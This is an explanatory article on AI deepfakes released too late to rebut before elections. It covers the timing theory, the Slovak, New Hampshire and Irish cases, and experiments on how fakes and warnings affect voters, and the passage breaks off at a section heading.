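# Last-minute election deepfakes: fake recordings released too late to rebut

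## What a last-minute deepfake is and why timing matters

According to Brewminate, an audio recording spread online two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk about rigging the vote. The recording was an AI-generated fake, and his party had only until the polls closed to convince voters of that.

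A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A last-minute deepfake is a deceptive deepfake about an election, released so late that it is difficult to correct before people vote. The rebuttal window is the time between the fake's first public appearance and the close of voting. No fixed number of hours makes a fake "last-minute", because some fakes take longer to expose than others. Journalists can quickly expose a doctored clip of a public speech if the original is in circulation, but a supposed private phone call has no original to compare it with. The window also differs between voters. Someone who votes in the morning has less time to hear a correction than someone who votes that evening, and neither the fake nor the correction can affect a postal vote cast a week earlier.

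In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) gave an early warning about timing. They compared an election to a professional sports draft, in which teams pick players in turn. If a fake video scares teams into passing over a player, exposing it the next day doesn't undo their picks. They call such moments "decisional chokepoints". An attacker has to release the fake early enough for it to circulate but too late for the victim to debunk it. Chesney and Citron thought well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

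### What does not count

Plenty of the news that breaks late in a campaign is true. In October 2016 The Washington Post published a genuine 2005 recording of Donald Trump talking crudely about women. Eleven days before the vote, the FBI director, James Comey, announced that the bureau was reopening its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. Americans call damaging news that breaks just before an election an October surprise, whether it is true or false. The economist Richard Holden, writing in the UNSW column *Vital Signs*, uses the term only for a story deliberately timed to influence the election. He counts the tape as one but says nothing suggests that Comey's announcement was timed that way. A genuine recording released late brings a different danger, which is that the politician can dismiss it as a fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend.

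The 2017 hack and leak against Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign had the timing of a last-minute deepfake, but it released documents, many of them authentic, rather than a fake recording. Gigabytes of stolen campaign data appeared online on Friday 5 May, two days before the final round of France's election. According to *Successfully Countering Russian Electoral Interference* (2018), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, the cache combined real emails with forged ones. The campaign replied at 11:56 pm, four minutes before the start of a silence period that, according to Fortune (2017), forbade politicians from commenting on the leak.

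AI content that is openly labelled as such also falls outside the definition. Schneier on Security's *AI and the 2024 US Elections* (2024) describes a Republican advertisement that showed ruined cities under a re-elected Joe Biden and was billed as an "AI-generated look" at the future. Satire is usually open about its use of AI too. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. Mocking face-swaps are obvious attacks, while a speech that a candidate has had dubbed into another language is hidden and flattering, but authorised. The paper reserves the word "deepfake" for hidden attacks, which is narrower than common usage. Labels can also be used deceptively. Some of the other AI recordings that circulated in Slovakia carried no disclaimer until 15 seconds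 into a 20-second clip.

Deceptive election fakes can be persuasive or procedural. A persuasive fake, such as the Slovak audio, aims to change what voters think of a candidate. A procedural fake misleads people about whether, when or how to vote, or about which candidates are still running. The standard example is the robocalls in Biden's voice that urged New Hampshire residents not to vote in the 2024 primary. The R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, written a month before the 2024 US election, judged fakes of the two presidential candidates "few and inconsequential" and advised voters to watch for fakes about the election process instead.

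### The argument in four premises

The fear that a last-minute deepfake could decide an election rests on four claims:

1. The fake reaches many voters before polls close.
2. Correction reaches or convinces too few of them.
3. Those who believe the fake change their vote or stay at home.
4. There are enough such people to matter.

All four have to hold. The argument includes staying at home because people trying to sway elections late have deliberately tried to keep voters there. The Atlantic Council's *The "Macron Leaks" Operation* reproduces instructions that appeared on a pro-Trump Reddit forum the day before the French vote: "First priority is to get Macron voters to stay home." The people who wrote the instructions reasoned that, so close to an election, discouraging people from voting is much easier than winning them over to Macron's opponent, Marine Le Pen.

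Releasing a fake shortly before a vote leaves less time to rebut it, but also less time for it to spread. The French leak shows how hard this balance is to judge, even afterwards. Chesney and Citron attribute its failure partly to a release that left Macron's team and the press enough time to point out the flaws. CSIS instead argues that the release came so close to the silence period that the material had too little time to spread, and that the timing itself looked suspicious. Both also blame clumsy work by the attackers, so the case doesn't show whether the leak came too early or too late. A rumour can spread within hours, though. Two days before the leak, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted forged papers about an offshore account of Macron's, two hours before the last televised debate. Le Pen alluded to such an account on air less than four hours after the post.

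### Credibility against scrutiny

False or doubtful stories timed for an election long predate AI. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2016), an early draft of what became the main theoretical work on the subject, collects several. Six days before Russia's 2012 presidential election, state television revealed an alleged plot to kill Vladimir Putin. The channel said it had received the information ten days earlier but did not explain the delay, and commentators doubted the story because of its timing. In September 2004, the American network CBS broadcast documents that seemed to show that George W. Bush had shirked his military service. Twelve days later, with the election still six weeks away, CBS News reported that its source had lied. Why didn't the source wait until the last week, when nobody could have exposed the documents in time?

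Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2018) model this decision, with proofs in a 2017 working version of the paper. In the model, a sender, such as an opposition party, may obtain damaging material about a candidate at a random time. Only the sender knows whether closer scrutiny is likely to confirm it. The sender can release the material immediately, hold it for later or never release it. Voters see when the story appears, follow any scrutiny it receives and form a belief by election day. The sender cares only about that final belief.

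Every sender benefits from credibility, meaning how much voters trust a story when it first appears. An early release also brings more scrutiny, which helps a sender whose story is true and hurts one whose story is false. False stories must therefore come out later on average. If they came out at the same times as true ones, voters would trust early and late stories equally, and anyone with a false story would do best to hold it back. Voters who understand this trust early stories more. In equilibrium, the extra trust a faker gains from releasing early exactly offsets the extra risk of exposure. A sender with a true story benefits from both the trust and the scrutiny, so she releases it as soon as she has it.

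Voters should therefore grow warier as the election approaches. They should not dismiss every late story, though, because some true material turns up in the final days and whoever has it will publish it. In the model, when a story appears, even on the last day, voters think worse of the candidate than they would if none had. When voters can detect fakes faster, senders release fewer false stories and wait longer before releasing the false stories they still use.

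A simplified example with invented numbers gives an idea of how much timing matters. Voters give a new allegation a 50% chance of being true. Scrutiny never discredits a true story, and it exposes a fake with probability 0.8 if the release is early and 0.2 if it is late. By Bayes' rule, voters who see no exposure believe the story with probability *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *q*)), where *m* is its initial credibility and *q* is the probability that a fake is exposed. The faker gains that level of belief if the fake survives and nothing if it is exposed.

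| | Early release | Late release | Late release, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial credibility | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Chance that scrutiny exposes a fake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Belief in an unexposed story | 83% | 56% | 21% |
| Faker's expected gain in belief | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Voters have less reason to believe a late story that hasn't been debunked, because there has been less time to check it, but a faker still gains far more by waiting. Someone with a true story should release it early, because voters would then end up 83% confident in it rather than 56%. To cancel the faker's advantage, voters would have to give late stories only about a 17% chance of being true before any checking, which makes sense only if false late stories outnumber true ones by nearly five to one. If a fake is equally likely to be exposed each day, the two exposure probabilities roughly match releases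 two weeks and two days before the vote.

### The test on presidential scandals

Gratton and colleagues checked the prediction against a list of scandals involving US presidents from 1977 to 2008, which the political scientist Brendan Nyhan had compiled from first mentions in The Washington Post. They kept the first terms of the five presidents who ran for re-election, which left 15 scandals, and traced each through later news reports, court decisions and books. They coded a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed damaging conduct by the president, close family or political associates, and as fake if a libel case succeeded or everyone involved was eventually cleared.

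Most of the fake scandals broke in the last quarter before the election, while the real ones were spread over the whole term. One of the fakes was "Billygate", the claim in October 1980 that Jimmy Carter's brother was a Libyan agent of influence. The difference in timing was not statistically significant over the whole term (p = 0.114, where researchers normally require less than 0.05), but it was over the last 60 weeks before the vote (p = 0.003).

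The second figure is based on only ten scandals, and "fake" here means an allegation that did not hold up, which is quite different from a forgery. The dates are consistent with deliberate delay, but they would look the same if false stories reached the people who released them later than true ones did, as the economists acknowledge. The test supports the claim that dubious stories cluster before US presidential elections, but it did not examine whether those stories affect votes.

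### Where deepfakes depart from the model

Senders in the model wait for material to arrive, but someone who makes a deepfake doesn't have to. This difference matters less than others, because the model's results still hold if senders of false stories have them from the start.

In the model, scrutiny is public, so everyone who heard the story also learns if it is exposed as fake. In reality, some people hear only the story. Chesney and Citron cite a study of Facebook users in which people who had consumed fake news almost never read a fact-check that might have debunked it. Voters may also fail to notice when a clip first appeared, especially if a friend forwards it, in which case they cannot discount it for being late. Partisans also do not share the model's 50% starting point.

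Exposure also harms a faker less than it does in the model. In the model, scrutiny of a false scandal eventually shows that the candidate is fit for office, so a failed attack leaves the sender worse off than saying nothing, and that risk prevents some false stories from being released. Exposing a deepfake proves only that one clip was false. If its maker is anonymous, nobody's reputation suffers and another clip can follow. These differences all favour the faker. However, every story in the model reaches its full audience on the day of release, whereas a clip from an unknown account has only the hours left before the vote to reach an audience.

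Fakes about voting procedures do not fit the model well. A message about tomorrow's polling hours has to arrive today, so its lateness is no reason for suspicion. But voters can check it against an official source, which they cannot do with a leaked conversation.

### What observers found in Taiwan and India

If late release works so well, deceptive deepfakes should be common before elections. Daepp and colleagues looked for them in Taiwan and India, which both had heavy online propaganda and national elections in 2024. They held 55 interviews with 72 people, 35 of them in Taiwan and 37 in India. The Taiwanese interviews ran from December 2023 to January 2024, around the 13 January vote, and were with fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who work against disinformation. The Indian interviews took place in June 2024, just after voting ended, and also included people who make political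 content, such as influencers, consultants and advertisers.

The fact-checkers and journalists had expected many deceptive fakes of candidates but saw few. Indian creators mostly used AI for voter outreach, flattering images and jokes, and often made its use obvious to protect themselves from lawsuits and lost business. Daepp and colleagues report that deceptive deepfakes were largely confined to periods when perceptions were contested and changing fast, such as pre-election media blackouts and border skirmishes. They attribute this to social context, because a fake has to fit what people already find plausible. The head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center recognised a doctored video of an American politician without any software, because a real statement of that kind would have caused an international outcry.

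The clustering fits the model, since a blackout weakens scrutiny. But it is a judgement based on interviews, mostly with experts, without a count of fakes by date. Daepp and colleagues also did not interview creators in Taiwan, where foreign interference was a central worry. A low total is less reassuring for this hazard than for most, because one fake at the right moment could be enough to cause harm. Daepp and colleagues credit fear of prosecution and reputational damage with keeping numbers down, but these fears deter campaigns and influencers far more than anonymous accounts or operators abroad.

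## How the fakes spread and were answered in Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland

Three well-documented fakes were exposed before election day: a conversation in Slovakia in September 2023, a phone message in New Hampshire in January 2024 and a news bulletin in Ireland in October 2025. These cases test the first two premises, that a late fake reaches many voters and that correction reaches or convinces too few of them.

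### Slovakia: a fake conversation in the silence period

The Slovak clip lasted two minutes and 13 seconds. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the newspaper Denník N, while two cloned voices discussed how to rig the election. In a translated transcript published by the International Press Institute, a press-freedom organisation, the fake Šimečka talks about votes from Roma settlements, and the fake Tódová wonders whether her reward will be a raffle prize. The sound was poor, so the clip had subtitles. Tódová later said it sounded like her voice but was "so stupid that I just laughed".

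The subject suited the moment, though. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, cites a survey in which up to 54% of Slovak voters feared election fraud, and several parties had campaigned on the theme. Her investigation for the Investigative Center of Ján Kuciak, a Slovak newsroom, traced how the clip spread, and the International Press Institute has since published a more detailed timeline. Slovaks voted on Saturday 30 September. The clip appeared on the Thursday:

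| Time, 28 September 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posts it on Telegram |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| about 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link, and her newspaper alerts the police |
| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP begin work |
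| 15:58 | Denník N posts a short statement that the video is a hoax |
| 16:41 | The police warn on Facebook about manipulated recordings |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis |
| 22:47 | Denník N posts a longer statement, with comment from the interior ministry |

The first denial came just under four hours after Harabin's post and 53 minutes after Marček's, which gave the clip its largest audience. Independent confirmation came only late in the evening, but still a full day, Friday, before the polls opened.

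AFP needed six hours because it had no original to compare the clip with and no detection software it trusted. Its fact-checker, Robert Barca, consulted specialists in technology, social platforms and hybrid threats, then listed the passages where the intonation was unnatural. He told Kőváry Sólymos that AFP was alerted to the posts by outside experts, not by Meta, which owns Facebook and pays AFP to check facts there.

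Harabin's post of the clip drew more than 13,000 views on Telegram. Marček's posts drew about 50,000 on Facebook, where users reshared them 3,236 times. Barca put the total above 100,000 views and mentioned another 30,000 from a single Instagram post. Slovakia has about 3.5 million Facebook users, so 100,000 views would amount to 3% of them if nobody watched twice. These figures come from an article published in November, so they may include views from after the vote, but they leave out the chain emails and private messages that also carried the clip. Most of the sharing on Facebook happened on personal profiles, which the researchers' monitoring tool did not cover.

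The clip therefore reached a real but limited audience, much of it through two politicians. In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), De Nadal and Jančárik argue that the role of politicians has been neglected. Research on online misinformation tends to treat it as separate from what politicians say, but in Slovakia prominent politicians are among its main spreaders.

### What the silence period prevented

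Slovakia's silence period begins 48 hours before election day, according to the OSCE, the intergovernmental body that observes elections in Europe. The clip therefore appeared on the first day of that period. The International Press Institute describes the rule as a ban on media reports about the election and on public comment by politicians.

Denník N, the police and AFP still published responses on the first day, an interior ministry official commented, and Šimečka dismissed the recording as "colossal, blatant stupidity". The rule probably limited how often the denials were repeated. Newspapers and broadcasters could not spend Friday covering the hoax as they would have covered any other campaign story, and Šimečka could not campaign against it. Nobody has measured how many people who heard the clip also saw a denial, so the size of this effect is unknown.

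The rule did little to stop the people spreading the story. Marček posted the clip during the silence period, and on Friday evening Russian state television broadcast an interview in which Harabin claimed there were many signs of a rigged election.

Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation attacks for Šimečka's party, complained to the International Press Institute that "the damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days." Journalists and the police responded within hours, so his complaint fits the platforms better. Facebook labelled Marček's post as false that same day, after AFP's analysis, but the post was still up in November. Slovakia's media regulator alerted Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and according to Kőváry Sólymos they blocked or deleted copies. Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023) is more critical, reporting that Meta left a removal request unanswered and that its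 policy on manipulated media covered video but not audio. Telegram left the clip online.

### An unidentified maker

Harabin had forwarded the video from a private Telegram account called "Gabika Ha", the earliest publicly known source. He had forwarded posts from that account 27 times before. When Kőváry Sólymos asked him about the clip, he said he did not remember sharing anything like it. His spokesman later called the sharing a "private decision".

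On the morning the clip appeared, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to help Šimečka's party win through bribery and blackmail. The accusation resembles the plot of the fake conversation. Daniel Milo, who then led the interior ministry's centre against hybrid threats, saw the similarity but said he could not prove a connection.

Tódová filed a criminal complaint alleging defamation and harm to the rights of others, according to the International Press Institute's *Slovakia*. In January 2024 the prosecutor's office declined to open an investigation, telling her there was no recognisable offence. It must have reconsidered, because Women Press Freedom reports that a prosecutor was investigating by March and that Tódová testified on 6 March. That appears to be the last reported step. Šimečka's party had already lost the election to Robert Fico's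 Smer, by about 18% to 23%, and whether the clip contributed is disputed.

### New Hampshire: 9,581 phone calls

The New Hampshire fake was much easier to trace. On the morning of Saturday 20 January 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician who was familiar with AI tools. Seventy-six minutes later, the magician sent back two recordings in a clone of Joe Biden's voice. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. These details come from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which sets out the case against Kramer by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator.

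On Sunday evening, two days before the state's presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. People who answered, or played the voicemail later, heard a fake Biden voice tell them to "save your vote for the November election". The caller ID showed a number linked to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. He was not on the ballot because New Hampshire was voting earlier than the national party allowed. Kramer told investigators he wanted a local number because people would be more likely to pick up.

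The number of calls overstates the number of people involved. Kramer said his list had 5,000 registered Democrats, and nobody knows how many of them listened to the end. The audience was smaller than the Slovak clip's, but Kramer had chosen people who were likely to vote in that primary.

His choice of number also alerted the former chair to the calls. The first confused recipient rang at about 6:17 pm, minutes after the calling began, and ten more had called by eight o'clock. The former chair left a restaurant dinner to start correcting the message and reported it to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning. The office issued a public warning that day, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024). The White House also confirmed on Monday, the day before the vote, that the recording was fake.

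### Why a plain statement was enough

The attorney general's office issued the warning before it had finished investigating. It could say only that the voice appeared to be artificial "based on initial indications", and it did not know who had made the calls. It could still tell voters to disregard the message, because voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November, and that would have been true even if Biden had recorded the message himself.

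The false claim concerned a public rule, so the authority that applies the rule could correct it in a sentence. Šimečka and Tódová could immediately deny their supposed conversation, but listeners who distrusted them had to wait for experts to assess the intonation and then trust that assessment.

An official statement still has to reach the people who received the call, and there is little evidence on whether it did. Three voters later sued over the robocall. According to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three realised that the caller was not Biden, and they all voted. But people who join a lawsuit about voting rights are probably more attentive than most. The court also accepted that the League of Women Voters, a civic group that joined the suit, had spent money and staff time advising voters affected by the calls.

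### What happened to Kramer and the phone companies

Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace the calls, but within about two weeks telecommunications companies had traced them to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put them onto the network, and then to the firms that had placed them for Kramer. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later. Phone companies keep records and answer subpoenas, which helps to explain why investigators got further with the calls than reporters did with a hidden Telegram account.

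In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay the FCC $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It had verified 3,000 of the calls, applied a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The fine was for the false caller ID. Calls with a cloned voice from Kramer's own number would not have broken the caller ID law, although the FCC had confirmed two weeks after the primary that its existing limits on artificial voices in calls cover AI-generated ones.

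The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced Kramer's indictment in May 2024. He stood trial on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of them all in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer did not deny making the calls. He testified that he meant them as a warning about AI, and he argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, held against the national party's wishes, was a meaningless straw poll.

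The League of Women Voters and the three voters had also sued Kramer, Lingo and two calling companies. Lingo settled. The calling companies accepted a court order in which they acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to a filing published by the League of Women Voters (2025). Kramer never answered the suit. In November 2025 a federal judge approved damages of $7,500 for each voter and an injunction against similar calls (US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Order*, 2025).

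The League of Women Voters calls the ruling a "critical precedent", which seems overstated. Kramer did not defend himself, so the court took the factual allegations as true. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant section of the Voting Rights Act, which other courts disagree about.

Days after the order, Kramer said he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. Kramer, who organised the calls, has been ordered to pay large penalties but has no criminal conviction, while the carrier agreed to a seven-figure settlement. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to the Associated Press' *FCC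 considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

### Ireland: a bulletin that cancelled the election

The Irish fake combined a candidate's fabricated statement with a false claim about procedure. In the week of the presidential election on Friday 24 October 2025, a Facebook account posted what looked like a news bulletin from RTÉ, the public broadcaster. According to The Irish Times, an AI copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn. An AI copy of Connolly then confirmed it "with great regret", and someone in a fake crowd called out "No, Catherine". A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival Heather Humphreys would automatically become president.

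Parts of this were absurd, but a withdrawal was plausible because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning earlier that month, too late to come off the ballot paper.

The video imitated RTÉ's presenters and bulletin format. The account's name, "RTÉ News AI", suggested that the content was AI-generated, but a viewer could easily miss the last two letters. Meta removed the account for breaking its rules, which forbid impersonation.

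The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. Marček's posts in Slovakia had about ten times as many shares per view. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The video came from a little-known account, which is less able to spread a post than a former member of parliament like Marček.

No one needed forensic work to refute the bulletin, because Connolly had not withdrawn and anyone could check RTÉ's real news. Getting it taken down was harder. Meta acted on the Wednesday, two days before the vote, after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted it. Ireland's media regulator also contacted Meta to ask what it had done and remind it of its duties under EU law. The Irish Times report does not identify anyone behind the account.

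Connolly won the election, but a poll the week before had put her on 38% to Humphreys's 20%, so her victory is poor evidence that the fake was harmless. The timing also helped, because if the same video had been posted at 8 p.m. on Thursday and stayed up for the same 12 hours, its false claim that there was no election would still have been online while people were voting on Friday morning.

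## Whether late deepfakes change votes

A week after Slovakia voted, The Times of London asked in a headline whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes. The Czech journalist Ondřej Kundra writes in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) that there is no way to gauge definitively how far the fake influenced the result, although the article's subtitle treats the matter as settled. Kundra gives one reason to take the claim seriously. A week before the recording began to circulate, 30% of voters were still undecided, and a late message can move undecided voters without overcoming a settled loyalty.

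Afifi's *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, written in early 2024, argues that AI-generated misinformation played a key role in motivating disenchanted voters, which helped Robert Fico, the leader of Smer. Afifi calls the analysis "speculative and hypothetical" because the data were not yet available. The paper suggests that the clip could have worked by bringing people out to vote, but it doesn't measure whether it did.

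De Nadal and Jančárik think the claim ignores why so many Slovaks wanted Fico. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media profiles had been active since at least 2010. Trust in the media was at a historic low, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and sympathy for Russia had recovered before the election as people tired of the war in Ukraine. These conditions explain Smer's strength well, but they all existed before the clip appeared, so they can't rule out that it also moved some votes in the last two days. Distrust also made the clip easier to believe, and De Nadal and Jančárik find it "hard to imagine more fertile ground for the deepfake".

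### What the polls can and cannot show

The suspicion of a late swing comes largely from polls. The last surveys before the vote showed Smer and Progressive Slovakia close, and election-night exit polls showed Progressive Slovakia ahead by one or two percentage points. Smer won the official count by five points.

The gap between the exit polls and the count cannot show that the clip changed votes, because exit pollsters question people who have already voted. Someone who heard the clip on Thursday and switched to Smer on Saturday would have told the pollster "Smer", so the clip's effect would appear in both the exit poll and the count. The exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and the head of Focus, one of the polling companies, admitted a mistake. Had they been right, they would have been evidence against a swing to Smer, since the clip was already out when people voted. De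 Nadal and Jančárik suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, which would make Smer look weaker than it was.

Comparing the last pre-election polls with the count makes more sense, because the clip appeared between the two. However, Slovak law also bans polling in the final 48 hours, according to The Dial, so no survey was taken between the clip's release and the vote. Any difference between the last polls and the result combines polling error, late decisions made for other reasons and the clip's effect, and nobody can separate them.

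### How many votes the clip needed to move

In the official count, Smer received about 681,000 votes and Progressive Slovakia about 533,000, a gap of 148,000. A voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two votes, while a Progressive Slovakia supporter who stays home changes it by one. To give a rough limit on the recording's effect, the table compares the number of people needed to produce the whole gap with the roughly 100,000 views that fact-checkers recorded on Facebook.

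| What the clip made people do | Change in the gap per person | People needed | Compared with 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer | 2 | 74,000 | 74% |
| Stay at home, or choose a third party, instead of voting for Progressive Slovakia | 1 | 148,000 | 148% |
| Turn out for Smer instead of staying at home | 1 | 148,000 | 148% |

Even 74% is far too generous to the clip, because most viewers would not have been Progressive Slovakia supporters. If one in five had been, and all of them had switched to Smer, the gap would have changed by 40,000 votes. The true share of supporters may well have been lower, since much of the audience followed two politicians hostile to the party.

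The Facebook figure is an uncertain measure of the audience, because it may count some people twice and leaves out other platforms, private messages and chain emails. To allow for all the hidden sharing, suppose that every supporter of Progressive Slovakia heard the clip. For switching alone to explain the result, the party must have started with about 607,000 supporters and lost 74,000 of them, or one in eight, to Smer. It seems unlikely that a crude and quickly denied recording moved that many pro-Western voters to a party opposed to military aid for Ukraine. A combination of switching, abstention and extra turnout for Smer could also explain the result, but the clip would have had to influence more people in total.

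The gap between the two largest parties makes it very unlikely that the clip put Fico's party, Smer, in first place, but a smaller effect can't be ruled out. Fico needed a coalition to govern, and one of his partners, the Slovak National Party, cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 20,000 votes. Without it, he would have had to find another ally. There is no evidence that the clip brought that party any votes, but a fake could decide who governs by changing far fewer votes than the gap between the top two parties suggests.

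### Whether a fake video persuades better than a false sentence

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a fake, because researchers choose at random who sees it. Two US experiments in autumn 2020, with about 5,700 participants, compared fabricated videos of politicians with false text headlines and false audio. According to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, a summary of the findings, the videos made people think worse of the politician, but only about as much as other fake news and ordinary negative advertisements did. Participants were more likely to dismiss a scandal if it hurt their own party. *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio* notes that the researchers made the videos with technology industry partners. The fakes were therefore good for their time, but tools have improved enormously since 2020.

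A newer Irish experiment had a similar result. Participants received a fabricated story about either Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, or Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, as audio, video or plain text, placed between two true stories. They then said whether they remembered the event and what they thought of the politician. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain-text misinformation* reports that the deepfakes could deceive people but did not clearly outperform text.

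If a false sentence does as much damage as a fake recording, AI adds little to the harm done to each person who sees the lie, but it could increase the number of people who see it. Participants in an experiment look at whatever the researchers show them, whereas a rumour on social media has to compete for attention. A recording may attract more attention than a sentence, though neither experiment tested this.

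### Viewers who know the video is fake

A deepfake may still influence people who are warned about it in time. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on this, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like a secretly filmed video of a fictional local official admitting he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group in the first two experiments saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

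Participants rated the person's guilt and explained their answers. The table shows the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, confession inaudible | 12% | 10% | – |
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, with warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Genuine video, no warning | – | 90% | 83% |
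| Genuine video, falsely flagged as a deepfake | – | 66% | 79% |

The warning helped, but about half of those who received it still relied on the confession. Even among participants who said they believed the video was a deepfake, between 45% and 54% used it as evidence of guilt. In the first experiment, people warned about the fake averaged 0.87 on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), compared with −0.40 in the control group. That difference is 0.96 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. In the second experiment, the difference was 0.60 standard deviations.

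These numbers overstate the harm to a real candidate. Participants knew only what the researchers told them about Carter, whereas voters usually have years of impressions of a party leader. The story was also fictional, so participants could reasonably guess that Carter was guilty in it even though the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this framing may explain part of the result. But the experiments also overstate how well warnings work, because participants were warned before they saw the video, while in an election most people encounter the fake first and the correction later, if at all.

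*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a similar pattern with a fictional driver accused of fleeing the scene. In an experiment with about 1,250 people, every group that saw the deepfake rated him as more likely to be guilty than the control group did. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) found that labels often helped people remember which videos were fake. These findings are compatible, because a voter can remember that a clip was fake and still like the candidate a little less.

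### How quickly the damage fades

The best evidence on real politicians comes from Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, whose work Petrova (2026) describes in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In 2021 they recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extremist speech against immigrants. Participants answered questions at the start, after two days and after five days.

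Most viewers found the fakes hard to believe, yet their opinion of the politician fell. Fact-checks made them believe the video even less but did not restore that opinion. By the final survey, most of the damage had disappeared on its own.

A fake released two days before an election leaves voters' opinions no time to recover. The vote records what people think on one day, so an effect that would have vanished by the following week counts in full. This gives an attacker a reason to wait besides avoiding exposure, even if the victim rebuts the fake immediately.

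The videos did the most damage among people who had supported the politician, whose votes an attacker wants to remove. But a supporter who thinks less of a candidate may still prefer that candidate to every alternative, and the participants' wider political views did not change. The videos were also far out of character for both politicians, so a more plausible fake could do more or less harm.

### Small effects and close elections

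In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that fears about AI and elections are overblown because it is hard to persuade large numbers of people by any method. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments finding that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. One clip from an unknown account is therefore unlikely to change many votes, given how little professional campaigns achieve with months of repetition.

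This is a good reason to doubt large effects, but two of the essay's other points are less reassuring about the last days of a campaign. Simon and Altay expect voters' reliance on a few trusted sources to protect them, because AI can do little to make an untrustworthy source look trustworthy. The fake RTÉ bulletin in Ireland was an attempt to do that. They also acknowledge that AI content could have more influence where little other information is circulating, which is close to the situation during a silence period.

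Whether a small effect matters depends on the margin. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes. In a race that close, a fake heard by 100,000 voters would change the winner if 269 of them, about one in 370, switched from the leader to the runner-up. Even the American experiments with 5,700 participants were much too small to detect an effect of that size. The evidence against large effects makes it unlikely that a late deepfake could overturn a comfortable lead, but it does little to rule out overturning a lead of a few hundred votes. An attacker rarely knows in advance which races will be that close.

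### Calling a genuine recording fake

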